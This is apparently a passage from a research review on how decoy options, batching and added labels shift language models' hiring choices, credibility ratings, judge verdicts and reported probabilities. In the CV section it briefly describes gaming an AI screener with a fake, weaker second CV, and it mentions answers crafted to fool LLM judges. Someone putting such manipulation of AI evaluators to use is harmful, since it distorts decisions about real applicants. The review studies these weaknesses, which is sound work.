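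The significant result came from a search over many decoy positions. The maps for the two jobs with degrees have 40 positions each, and testing more positions makes it more likely that one will pass a significance test by chance. The pattern is regular across neighbouring positions and across jobs, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect as a whole, but this regularity is weaker evidence that the result at any single position is real.

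The engineering result also shows that a test with one decoy per job can miss an effect. Someone who tried only the master's graduate as the decoy would have concluded that GPT-4 was unbiased when hiring engineers.

### The decoy's gender

Valkanova and Yordanov next gave the target and competitor opposite genders, replacing "their" with "his" or "her", and then varied the decoy's gender. Qualifications stayed the same, so gender did not affect which candidate dominated which.

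In GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target more when both were the same gender. This was true for female targets (t(5) = 4.89, p < 0.01) and male targets (t(5) = −4.69, p < 0.01). Each test compares the average bias over the six jobs with a female decoy to that with a male decoy. In two jobs, adding an inferior man even reduced the superior woman's share.

Valkanova and Yordanov's tests of GPT-3.5 support the claim that a decoy helps more when it shares the target's gender. Their conclusion that the decoy worked only in that case is too strong, because they also report that a decoy almost always helped a male target, whatever the decoy's gender.

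GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average (t(5) = −0.17 for female targets and −0.46 for male ones). Gender had no visible influence in three of the six jobs. In the other three, the decoy worked better when it and the target were both of the gender that dominates the occupation. Valkanova and Yordanov acknowledge that six jobs are too few to establish such a pattern.

These results complicate audits for discrimination. Suppose a model hires more men from a pool with many men, some clearly weaker than others. The model may be favouring men as such, or the weaker men may be acting as decoys for the stronger ones. An auditor could remove the dominated candidates and rerun the selection to see whether the model still hires more men.

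### Warnings and role descriptions

An explicit warning did not reliably remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov added a long passage that defined ordinary and phantom decoys and gave an example with three interpreters. It also advised the model to compare candidates in pairs, ignore dominated and ineligible ones, and take its time. Across the six jobs, the average change in bias was not significant for either model (t(5) = 1.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for GPT-4).

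The warning's effect on GPT-4 varied by job, which the average does not show. It reduced and even reversed the decoy effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but slightly increased it for other jobs. A test on six jobs also has little statistical power. To reach the 1% level, the average change would have to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the changes between jobs. The result rules out that the warning works well for every job, but it may still help somewhat.

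The answer format also made the advice hard to follow, because the model had to reply with a single letter and could not write out any comparisons before choosing. Valkanova and Yordanov did not test step-by-step reasoning, which most leading models now use. A model might behave differently if it first noted that one nurse beats another on both criteria and then ruled out the weaker one.

Changing the description of the recruiter made no significant difference either. The four versions ranged from "You are an expert recruiter" to a longer passage about fairness, precision and freedom from subjective bias. An analysis of variance over the six jobs gave F(3,15) = 0.39 for GPT-3.5 and 1.40 for GPT-4. An employer therefore can't assume that asking for fairness in the prompt will protect against decoys.

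### The incentive to send a second CV

Decoys can enter an applicant pool by accident. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that the software that retrieves CVs for a model often selects broadly and may include clearly inferior candidates. A database may also hold two records for one person. The decoy in the nurse example could be the target's own CV from a year earlier, with one year less of each kind of experience.

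An applicant could create the same situation on purpose by sending a weaker, fake CV under another name along with their real one. If many applicants did this, recruiters would have to sort through a pool that was larger and weaker on average.

How well this would work outside the experiment is unclear. The applicant does not know who else will apply, and the second CV helps only if the main rivals do not dominate it too. Against a rival with 4 years of clinical experience and 5 of patient care, the nurse's decoy at 2 and 5 would be inferior to both candidates, and such decoys had little influence. No rival with less than 6 years of patient care could dominate a fake CV with 2 and 6 years, but when both attributes were measured in years, decoys that were worse than the target on both had the strongest effect. Valkanova and Yordanov also tested menus of three candidates, whereas a pool of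 50 applicants would already contain many accidental decoys.

### Realistic CVs and newer models

Real CVs are much harder to compare than pairs of numbers because they list many qualifications in different words, and one candidate rarely beats another on everything. Valkanova and Yordanov say their setup resembles a final round with few candidates left, but they warn that the results may not carry over to full CVs. Even their simple menus were not always balanced, since the target's share in some pairs was far from 50%. The researchers suggest that the order in which the prompt listed the two qualifications may have contributed to this imbalance.

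Later hiring studies use fuller CVs and newer models, but they mostly leave out the decoy. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether a model can detect that one CV dominates another, which decoys depend on. They generated CVs from real job advertisements and made better or worse versions by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

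When the CVs differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 87% or 93%, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% or 50%. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both reached at least 98%. Most errors were refusals to choose, including 90% of GPT-5's.

So the leading models of 2025 could usually recognise dominance in a full CV, but they sometimes mistook a small gap for a tie. An applicant who sends a fake second CV as a decoy could therefore hurt their own chances. If the model can't tell that the fake is worse, the two CVs may split the choices between them, as in the similarity effect.

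Castleman and colleagues argue that reliable choices between pairs are enough to rank a larger pool. This is true if software builds the ranking from separate pairwise comparisons, but not necessarily if a model sees the whole pool at once, because a decoy can still affect its choice. Their method could test this directly, using two CVs with different strengths and a third made by removing qualifications from one of them.

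Other recent experiments are related but don't fill this gap. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) tested 22 models, but only on pairs of CVs. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used 210 CVs for 14 roles and included rankings of several candidates. It found that comparisons depended on the order of the CVs. It also found that numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. Scoring each CV separately would also keep the decoy out of the prompt when the model scores the other candidates.

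In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) compared generated CVs of similar quality in groups of three, without adding a dominated one. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the middle option when the options were of lower quality. This helps to explain why He and Liu found a reversed decoy effect in the same model, using scenarios that included hiring. With an instruction to be conscientious, the model chose the target in 33.9% of pairs and 13.9% of menus with a decoy, yet it never chose the decoy. Assuming that every answer named a listed option, the lost choices must have gone to the competitor. In He and Liu's phone template, the competitor is second of three once the decoy is added. A preference for the middle position could produce that reversal even if the model ignored the decoy's qualities.

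## Does an extra answer or document change the grades a language model gives?

Yes, but it is less clear that the change favours one answer over another, as a decoy effect requires. In a 2024 experiment, a blatantly false article often raised the credibility rating a model gave to subtler misinformation. The rise was largest on one of three topics, and ratings fell more often than they rose when the model could not see its earlier ratings. More recent experiments show that an item's grade depends on the rest of the list, but they did not include a weak item meant to favour a particular rival.

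### A planted falsehood

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) compared how people and nine language models rated the credibility of medical articles. The articles addressed whether monoclonal antibodies can cure Covid-19, whether the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine can treat it, and whether ACE inhibitors and ARBs, two kinds of blood-pressure drug, can make it worse.

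For each question, the target article contained misinformation and the competitor contained correct information. Liu and He designed a third article, the decoy, to be obviously false. The decoy covered the same subtopic as the target, while the correct article covered a slightly different one. To sharpen the contrast, they added details such as the laboratory or the number of trial participants to the target's summary in the search results.

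The human experiment had 617 participants, all native English speakers without medical training. Each worked through four pages of search results on one topic, opened at least three articles per page and rated each one on a five-point scale. Two groups saw a decoy among the top three results, above the target in one group and below it in the other, while two control groups saw no decoy.

The models received the titles and full text of three articles in one prompt: the decoy, the target and the correct article. In the control condition, a random article replaced the decoy. Each model ran each prompt 45 times. The session version, which was closer to the human task, also included the model's ratings for the earlier pages, while the single-page version omitted them. The models were 2024 versions, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

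### How far the ratings moved

Liu and He counted a decoy effect when the target's average rating was significantly higher with the decoy than without it. These are the changes in the session version, with the human participants for comparison:

| Rater | ACE inhibitors and ARBs | Hydroxychloroquine | Monoclonal antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.15 | +0.46* | −0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.07 | +0.63* | −0.10 |
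| Llama 3 8B | +0.26* | +0.60* | −0.21* |
| GPT-4o | +0.49* | +0.39* | +0.33* |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.19* | −0.08 | −0.51* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.09 | +0.26* | +0.24* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.47* | +0.51* | +0.37* |
| People, all sessions | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.05 |

An asterisk marks a change that is significant at the 5% level. The table omits Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku because their published averages contradict their test statistics. Those averages are almost identical to the figures for Llama 3 70B, so the paper probably contains the wrong rows.

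Across the seven models, the target gained 0.17 points on average. The gain was 0.40 points for hydroxychloroquine, 0.11 for the blood-pressure drugs and zero for monoclonal antibodies, so hydroxychloroquine accounts for much of the average. The experiment has four pages of results per topic, which makes at most 12 sets of articles, no matter how many times each model ran the prompts.

Liu and He also conclude that larger and more recent models were more likely to show the effect. GPT-4o fits this pattern, as the only model in the table whose rating rose on all three topics. The Llama models do not, because the smallest model's rating rose on two topics and each larger model's rating rose on only one.

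The model's memory of earlier pages made a large difference. Going by the test statistics for all nine models, the session version produced 15 significant rises and 5 significant falls in 27 comparisons. The single-page version produced 6 rises and 8 falls, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its rating of the target on all three topics. Liu and He infer that session memory amplifies the decoy effect. It could amplify almost any early difference, since a model that can see a high rating on the first page may keep giving high ratings on the next three.

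### The human participants

Liu and He consider the effect more prevalent in models than in people. The overall counts are consistent with this, since none of the three human comparisons in the table is significant. But the tasks differed slightly, because the models received all three articles in full, while people chose which to open, and some never opened the decoy.

Liu and He therefore looked at smaller groups. Participants who opened the decoy before the target rated the target 0.49 points higher on the blood-pressure question, with no significant change on the other two. Those who opened all three top articles rated the target 0.41 points higher, but only on the monoclonal antibodies question. Those who already had an answer in mind rated the hydroxychloroquine target 0.54 points higher. These increases are about as large as most of the significant shifts in the models. However, participants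 with no prior answer rated the hydroxychloroquine target 0.57 points lower, a significant decrease.

So 3 of these 12 comparisons show a rise, a rate no lower than the 6 in 27 for models in the single-page version. But the human subgroups are weak evidence, because people who choose to open a dubious article may differ from people who do not. For those who opened the decoy first, the control averages are identical to the averages for all sessions, which suggests that Liu and He filtered only the group with the decoy. Their experiment supports the claim that models showed the effect more often when they had session memory and could not skip the decoy, but it does not establish that a person who read the same three articles in full would be less affected.

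### Ratings and choices

A decoy can raise an option's rating without changing which option is chosen. Choice shares add up to 100%, so one option can gain only if another loses, but ratings have no fixed total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge rates the target 3.0 and the correct article 4.2. If a decoy raises the target to 3.5 and leaves the correct article at 4.2, the gap narrows but the correct article still wins. If the correct article also rises, to 4.7, the judge has become more generous to both and the gap is unchanged. The rating matters on its own only when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, such as when a search engine hides every article rated below 3.3.

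In ratings, a decoy effect would be a rise in the target's rating relative to the competitor's. Liu and He do not include the correct article's ratings in their tables, but they report that every model still rated it highest on average when the decoy was present. The decoy therefore did not generally make the models prefer misinformation.

A decoy could plausibly make a model grade more generously in general. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models grade documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Each batch opened with four or eight documents that were either irrelevant or highly relevant, followed by documents of middling relevance that were the same in both cases. The GPT models and the smaller Llama gave the later documents higher scores after irrelevant ones in every set-up. The larger Llama did so only with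 four documents in each part, and with eight the difference was slightly reversed (p = 0.049). According to Liu and He's description of their prompts, the decoy came before the other two articles, so it could have raised both ratings in the same way.

Contrast cannot be the whole explanation, however. On the hydroxychloroquine question, GPT-4o rated the decoy higher on average (3.57) than the target (3.27) or the random article in the control prompt (3.06), yet the target's rating still rose. If a judge finds the added article more credible than the target, contrast with something worse cannot explain the target's gain. The cause may be corroboration, since two articles with misinformation on the same subtopic can seem to support each other. An experimenter could test this by adding an equally credible article that makes the target's claim, which would raise the target's rating if the cause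 is corroboration but not if it is contrast.

### Swapping the third answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) includes an appendix test of whether changing a third answer reverses the order of the other two. The test uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several models' answers to each. Llama 3 models judged answers A, B and C together, and then A, B and D. Tripathi and colleagues counted a reversal whenever A ranked above B in one set and below it in the other.

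| Place of the third answer | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| After A and B | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Before A and B | 17.0% | 13.5% |

The rates were somewhat lower, between 6.0% and 14.6%, when the models judged only how well the answers followed instructions. A and B appeared in the same positions in both sets, so a change in their order cannot explain the reversals.

Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the order reversed when a model judged the same three answers twice, so noise might explain many of the reversals. If a judge ranks A above B in 95% of its runs, two runs on an identical list will disagree 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time, close to the 10.5% in the table. The same two models also gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but not A over C) in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases, as one would expect if many of the answers were close in quality. The gap of more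 than six points between the rows is harder to attribute to noise, because there is no obvious reason for noise to depend on where the third answer stands.

When a model reports probabilities, an experimenter can measure how far the odds between A and B shift, not just whether their order changes, and compare that shift with the variation between identical runs. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) takes this approach. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), also included independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) among its criteria for consistent rankings and found "severe and widespread inconsistency" in the leading models of the time.

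Swapping C for D is a fair test of IIA, since the odds between A and B should be the same with either. The test can miss a violation if C and D both raise the odds of A over B by the same amount, because swapping them then leaves those odds unchanged.

But a reversal alone does not show an attraction effect. Tripathi and colleagues counted reversals in both directions, and they did not choose C or D to be dominated by A but not by B. D might be better or worse than both of the other answers.

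### Dominance in essays and code

Anyone can check whether one beer is cheaper and tastier than another, but essays have no agreed list of attributes or scores. One reader may think an essay with fewer examples is worse, while another may prefer it because it is shorter.

Code is somewhat easier because a computer can measure some of its attributes. Suppose program A is fast but needs a lot of memory, while program B is slow and needs little. A copy of A with a needless loop is an asymmetrically dominated decoy if it is slower than A, needs the same memory, and is still faster than B. A program that gives wrong results is not, because it is worse than both A and B. Even the copy with the loop is a decoy only for a judge that considers speed and memory. A judge that mostly looks at readability may rate all three programs equally or prefer the copy.

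Liu and He's experiment has the same problem. The judges rated only credibility, and the decoy was meant to be less credible than both the target and the correct article, so it was not asymmetrically dominated as the term has been defined since 1982. Only a shared subtopic linked it to the target. In Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring task, adding a third candidate inferior to both rivals changed little, so the rise in Liu and He's ratings may well have a different cause.

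Research on search engines often uses similarity in place of dominance. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a decoy as a document that closely resembles the target, is much less relevant and appears within five places of it. They found 2,317 such pairs in logs of people using Chinese search engines. After they adjusted for rank, task and user, they found that people were more likely to click on a document that had a decoy and rated it 0.14 to 0.36 points more useful. The raw averages differed significantly in only one of the three datasets. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eickhoff, in which human assessors gave an irrelevant document a higher relevance rating when a distinctly worse one was shown with it. Eickhoff's experiment is close to Liu and He's design and has the same weakness. Relevance is a single scale, so a document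 far below the target is usually below the other good results too.

A cleaner method is to damage a copy of one answer. Tripathi and colleagues did this for another purpose. They used prompts with three formatting instructions and generated answers that broke one, two or all three, which a program could check. An answer that breaks one instruction is worse than an otherwise identical answer that breaks none. In ordinary prose, though, the damage usually changes something else too. For example, cutting a paragraph of evidence also makes an essay shorter and perhaps easier to read.

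Rath and colleagues proposed a check for whole items that does not require a list of attributes, so it also works for prose. The same judge can compare the damaged copy with each rival to see whether the copy qualifies as a decoy.

### Assertive answers

The main experiment in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* alters one of two answers, without adding a third, and compares how pairwise and pointwise judges respond. The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They first compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the answer that the judge had rejected, with instructions to make it more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts.

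The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and in about 9% when the judge scored each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect was almost the same across the three styles and across the four judges. Tripathi and colleagues do not report results for a neutral rewrite, so some flips may come from close calls or from better wording. Pointwise scoring also makes ties more likely. In a separate set of answers matched for quality, the pointwise judges gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%.

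Their test with broken formatting instructions is more convincing because the correct verdict is known. When the researchers gave a more assertive tone to an answer that broke one or two instructions, pairwise judges became much worse at recognising that it was inferior, while pointwise judges stayed about as accurate as before. This supports pointwise scoring as a safeguard, though *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that other researchers have found pointwise judges easier to fool with answers written to exploit them, and pairwise judges closer to human opinion.

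An assertive tone is not a decoy, however, because it changes the option itself, as a "best seller" label does.

### Answers graded in batches

Putting many items into one prompt can cut costs. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, while a listwise judge can evaluate all 100 together. Teachers, moderators and researchers may also batch items that do not compete with each other, to avoid repeating the instructions.

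In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether items graded together affect each other's grades. Their materials included 2,000 short student answers, which a model had to mark as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They randomly divided the answers into batches of 25, then divided them again and compared the grades. One correct answer about an organism's range of tolerance got full marks alone and in one batch, but only "partial" in two others.

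For five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, a new division changed the decision on whether a student's answer was correct in 11% to 22% of cases. As a baseline, which the UltraFeedback test lacks, renaming the labels or rewording the instructions, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4% to 8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on student answers and on a second task, judging harmful comments. On a much easier task, giving reviews star ratings, under 4% of decisions changed.

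The order of the items in a batch mattered more than which items were in it. Xie and Alanwar estimate that the choice of neighbours alone accounted for 11% to 22% of the difference between batches, measured on an underlying scale of scores, and that the order of the neighbours and the item's own position accounted for most of the rest. Averaging over orders therefore helps only partly, and a majority vote over nine orders of each batch still left 52% to 60% of the changed decisions in place.

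Changes to individual grades barely affected overall accuracy. A standard measure of agreement with human labels never fell by more than 0.033 for the five main models, because some grades rose while others fell. Grades also shifted somewhat in one direction. For example, Qwen3-4B marked 43% of the student answers as correct when it graded them alone and 34% when it graded them in batches.

In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) found a similar balance in a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. They placed one relevant document in 30 batches and recorded how often the model identified it as relevant. In batches of ten, more than half of the variation appeared when the batch stayed identical. Reordering the documents accounted for another 36%, and replacing the other documents accounted for about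 9%. Huang and colleagues treat these shares as rough estimates because the sources of variation are not independent.

They also give an example in which it is reasonable for a document's grade to depend on the other documents. For a question about the ecological role of sea otters, a passage about how predators protect kelp forests from sea urchins looks irrelevant by itself, but it becomes relevant beside a passage about otters eating the urchins. A grade that changes with the surrounding documents is therefore not always a mistake. This differs from the beer example, where the dominated beer gives the buyer no information about the other two.

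Both experiments used randomly drawn neighbours. To turn either into a decoy test, a researcher would add a damaged copy of one answer, then a damaged copy of the other, and check whether the two additions moved the gap between the original answers' grades in opposite directions.

### What judge research mostly measures

Such tests are rare compared with work on position, length and style. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. A judge that picked at random would reverse half the time, so these judges were often choosing by position rather than by content. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the grading rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. *OSCAR* (2026), a statistical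 method for correcting rankings by LLM judges, has terms for position, length and whether the judge and the answer come from the same model family. It has no term for other answers on the list, and doesn't need one because its data consist of pairs.

A third answer can affect how two others are ranked. Many evaluations save money by comparing each model's answer with a common "anchor" answer instead of with every other model's answer. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the choice of anchor affected the results about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The correlation with human judgments was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst, depending on the judge. If an anchor beats nearly everything, two weaker answers will both lose to it and look alike, while an anchor of middling quality can separate them.

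## What do irrelevant options do to the probabilities a decision model reports?

Irrelevant options change the odds between the other options, though usually by too little to change the model's answer. In October 2026, researchers added options to questions for Jev, a commercial decision model. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, including options that received almost no probability themselves. Long lists of padding options shifted the odds much further. Adding an option that resembled the wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's odds, which is the reverse of an attraction effect, but the experiment did not include a true decoy.

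### Jev and its test questions

TypeSafe introduced the decision model Jev in September 2026. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes Jev as answering a yes/no question with the probability of "yes" and a choice question with a probability for each option. A program can then act on these numbers, for example by passing a customer's message to a human whenever the top probability is below 0.7. This rule makes sense only if 0.7 means the same thing whichever other options are listed. Jev's developer warns that it may not, because a choice answer is relative to its options.

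In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested this with 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13.0. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials and analysis code before taking any measurements. The texts were 1,000 messages from a banking collection with 77 possible intents, 1,000 requests from a broader collection with 150 intents, and, as a control, 500 news stories with four possible topics.

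For each text, the researchers first gave Jev the full list of labels. The right label and the wrong label with the highest average probability formed the basic pair. The researchers measured shifts only on the 647 texts where both labels had received at least 5% probability, since a decoy can hardly affect a choice that strongly favors one label.

They then added one of five kinds of third option: an unrelated label (such as a news topic for a banking message), a random label from the same collection, the label most similar to the right answer, the label most similar to the wrong answer, or a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

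### Separating a shift from noise

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and sometimes returns zero, which would make the log-odds undefined. Rajput and colleagues therefore added 0.005 to each probability:

L = ln[(P(right) + 0.005) / (P(wrong) + 0.005)]

They averaged L over both orders of the pair. The shift, ΔL, is L with the third option minus L without it.

Jev's probabilities also vary slightly when the same request is repeated. This noise would make even a truly irrelevant option look influential, because squaring the shifts turns random movements in both directions into positive numbers. The researchers ran each menu twice to estimate the noise, then subtracted it:

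Squared excess = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

Here n₃ is the difference between two runs of the three-option menu, and n₂ is the difference between two runs of the pair. The difference between two noisy runs has twice the variance of a single run, so the formula divides by two. The excess can be negative for one text, but its average over many texts estimates the squared shift that would remain without noise. The square root of that average is the typical size of the systematic shift. If the raw shift were 0.27 nats and the noise 0.16, the systematic part would be √(0.27² − 0.16²), or about 0.22.

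### One added option

Every kind of added option moved the odds by more than noise could explain. In the two intent collections, the systematic shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

| Added option | Typical shift, banking / broader collection | Average shift toward the right answer, option last | Same, option first | Banking answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
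| Unrelated label | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 5.6% |
| Random label | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong answer | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 14.7% |

The last column covers all 1,000 banking messages. For comparison, about 1% of answers changed between identical runs. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.855 without a third option to between 0.853 and 0.861 with one.

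Adding the unrelated label shifted the log odds by at least 0.20 nats, even though the label received at most 0.1% of the probability. The results were similar when the researchers kept only texts where the wrong answer had a probability of at least 10%, which suggests that rounding doesn't explain the shift. Rounding matters more at lower probabilities, where a change from 0.05 to 0.06 in the wrong answer's probability alone moves the log odds by 0.17 nats.

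The typical shift measures size and not direction. When direction is counted, an unrelated label's average shift was only +0.05, so the label must have helped the right answer on some texts and hurt it on others. Adding one would therefore be an unreliable way to promote a particular answer. It would still disrupt decisions based on a fixed threshold, because a shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 0.70 into about 0.63 or 0.76.

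A label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds toward the right answer by 0.10 nats (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.12). This is a similarity effect, since an attraction effect would have moved the odds toward the wrong answer.

A label similar to the right answer had no detectable average effect when it came last, although it should have hurt the right answer. Two small effects may be cancelling out. Unrelated and random labels in last place moved the odds toward the right answer by 0.03 to 0.05 nats, so perhaps any third option helps the right answer a little. If similarity to the wrong answer adds about 0.05 nats to that and similarity to the right answer subtracts about 0.05, the totals would be about 0.10 and close to zero.

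These results do not refute the attraction effects reported in product and hiring tasks. The added labels were worded like one of the answers, but the researchers did not design them to be dominated on measured attributes. A label's fit to a text, like relevance, varies along a single scale, so a label that fits badly is worse than both answers.

### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

Near-duplicates are a well-known problem for Luce's rule. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet, where "dog" and "cat" each have a probability of one half. If "feline" is added with the same strength as "cat", Luce's rule gives each word one third, so "dog" loses share even though nobody's taste in pets has changed.

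Tversky's 1972 theory, elimination by aspects, avoids this result. The chooser picks a feature at random, favoring important ones, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. "Cat" and "feline" share every feature that distinguishes them from "dog", so they are kept or discarded together when one of those features is picked. "Dog" keeps its probability of one half, and the other two get a quarter each.

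Rajput and colleagues used the paraphrase of the wrong answer to compare the two theories. The table gives average probabilities with the paraphrase in last place. The predictions are based on the average split before they added the paraphrase.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
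| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev fits neither theory exactly. The right answer kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wording, rather than the predicted half. In log-odds, Luce's rule predicts no shift between the right and wrong answers, and elimination by aspects predicts a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The measured shift was 0.365 nats, slightly more than halfway from Luce's prediction to that of elimination by aspects.

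That intermediate position depends partly on the order of the options. When the paraphrase came first, the shift was 0.57 nats, or 83% of the way to elimination by aspects. The paraphrase also had the largest effect on Jev's final choices, changing the top answer for 31% of the contested banking messages.

### Lists of up to 255 options

In a second experiment, Rajput and colleagues added up to 253 options to the pair. One version used unrelated labels, such as encyclopedia categories, emotions and news topics. The other, "same-domain" version used the rest of the collection's own labels until they ran out, so its longest lists also included unrelated ones. In these results, the right and wrong answers were always listed first.

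| Options | Typical shift, unrelated padding | Typical shift, same-domain padding | Accuracy, unrelated padding | Accuracy, same-domain padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.830 | 0.849 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.814 | 0.839 |

The shift grew each time the list doubled. A shift of 1 nat changes a probability of 0.70 to about 0.46 or 0.86, depending on its direction. But lists this long are uncommon. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a benchmark that includes Jev, choice questions have between 2 and 255 options, with a median of five.

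Unrelated padding did more harm than same-domain padding. With 255 options, it shifted the odds away from the right answer by 0.31 nats on average and received 6.8% of the probability. Some of that 6.8% may be reasonable, because the padding included names of emotions, which can describe an angry customer's message well. The researchers removed padding that resembled the intent labels, but that check did not compare the padding with the messages.

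Padding can also raise Jev's reported confidence without changing any probability. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, give the formula for a choice among n options, where p is the highest probability:

Confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1)

When two options have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, confidence is 0.40. Adding 253 options with zero probability raises confidence to about 0.70. A program that checks confidence against a fixed threshold could therefore accept an answer that it would have rejected without the added options.

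### Stronger rivals and longer lists

Jev's accuracy fell only slightly in part because the strongest wrong answer was already in the pair. A list that grows by adding random rivals becomes more likely to include a strong one. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, measured this kind of growth in Laya, a small open model that reads all the options together. They built nested lists, so that each longer question contained the shorter ones, and found that accuracy roughly followed this rule for K options:

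ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)] = a − c × ln(K − 1)

If a model obeyed independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and all rivals were equally strong, c would be 1. The fitted values were between 0.68 and 0.88, so accuracy fell more slowly than it would under those conditions. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with two options would be right 76% of the time with twelve if c is 0.75, and 63% if c is 1. When fitted on lists of up to six options, the rule predicted accuracy on most longer lists to within about one percentage point on average, but it failed on a mixed pool of 35 labels.

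Khan and colleagues also tracked the odds of the right answer against one fixed rival. Before Laya's temperature setting was applied, the log-odds rose by between 0.24 and 2.07 nats each time the list doubled. The added options helped the right answer against that rival, whereas unrelated padding eventually hurt it in Jev. The tests used synthetic texts labelled by a language model and did not control how similar the added options were to the rival.

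Laya's reported probabilities depend on the list of options partly because the released version divides its scores by a temperature that varies with the number of options. The temperature is 1.91 for two options and 1.00 for six to ten. On support tickets, the average gap between the scores of the right answer and the rival grew from 5.3 nats with two options to 6.0 with ten. After division, the reported log-odds grew from 2.8 to 6.0, so most of the rise comes from the temperature rather than from a change in the model's scores.

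Longer lists also make answers more sensitive to order. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, as a decision model and found that shuffling two options changed about 5% of its answers, while shuffling 20 changed 17% to 19%. For Jev 1.13, shuffling 20 options changed 3% to 5%. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that, over a series of reorderings, about 29% of Jev's initially correct answers became wrong at some point on questions with at least eight options, compared with 22% to 24% on questions with fewer options, although the two groups also contained different kinds of question.

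Reordering options that a model has nearly ruled out can change its answer. Huang and colleagues kept the three strongest options in place and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, almost as many as the 17.8% changed by a full shuffle. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%. Position bias toward the strongest options cannot explain these changes, because those options kept their places and letters.

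### One yes/no question per option

To test pointwise judging, Rajput and colleagues sent Jev a yes/no question for each option, all in the same call. An earlier check had shown that questions in one call do not affect each other. In that check, adding up to 128 unrelated questions changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.0006.

Using "yes" probabilities removed nearly all the dependence on the list. No added option or padding, up to 128 options, shifted the ratio of these probabilities by more than about 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking a choice question. With 128 options, its accuracy was 0.693, compared with 0.849 for a choice question. Ties were too rare to explain the gap.

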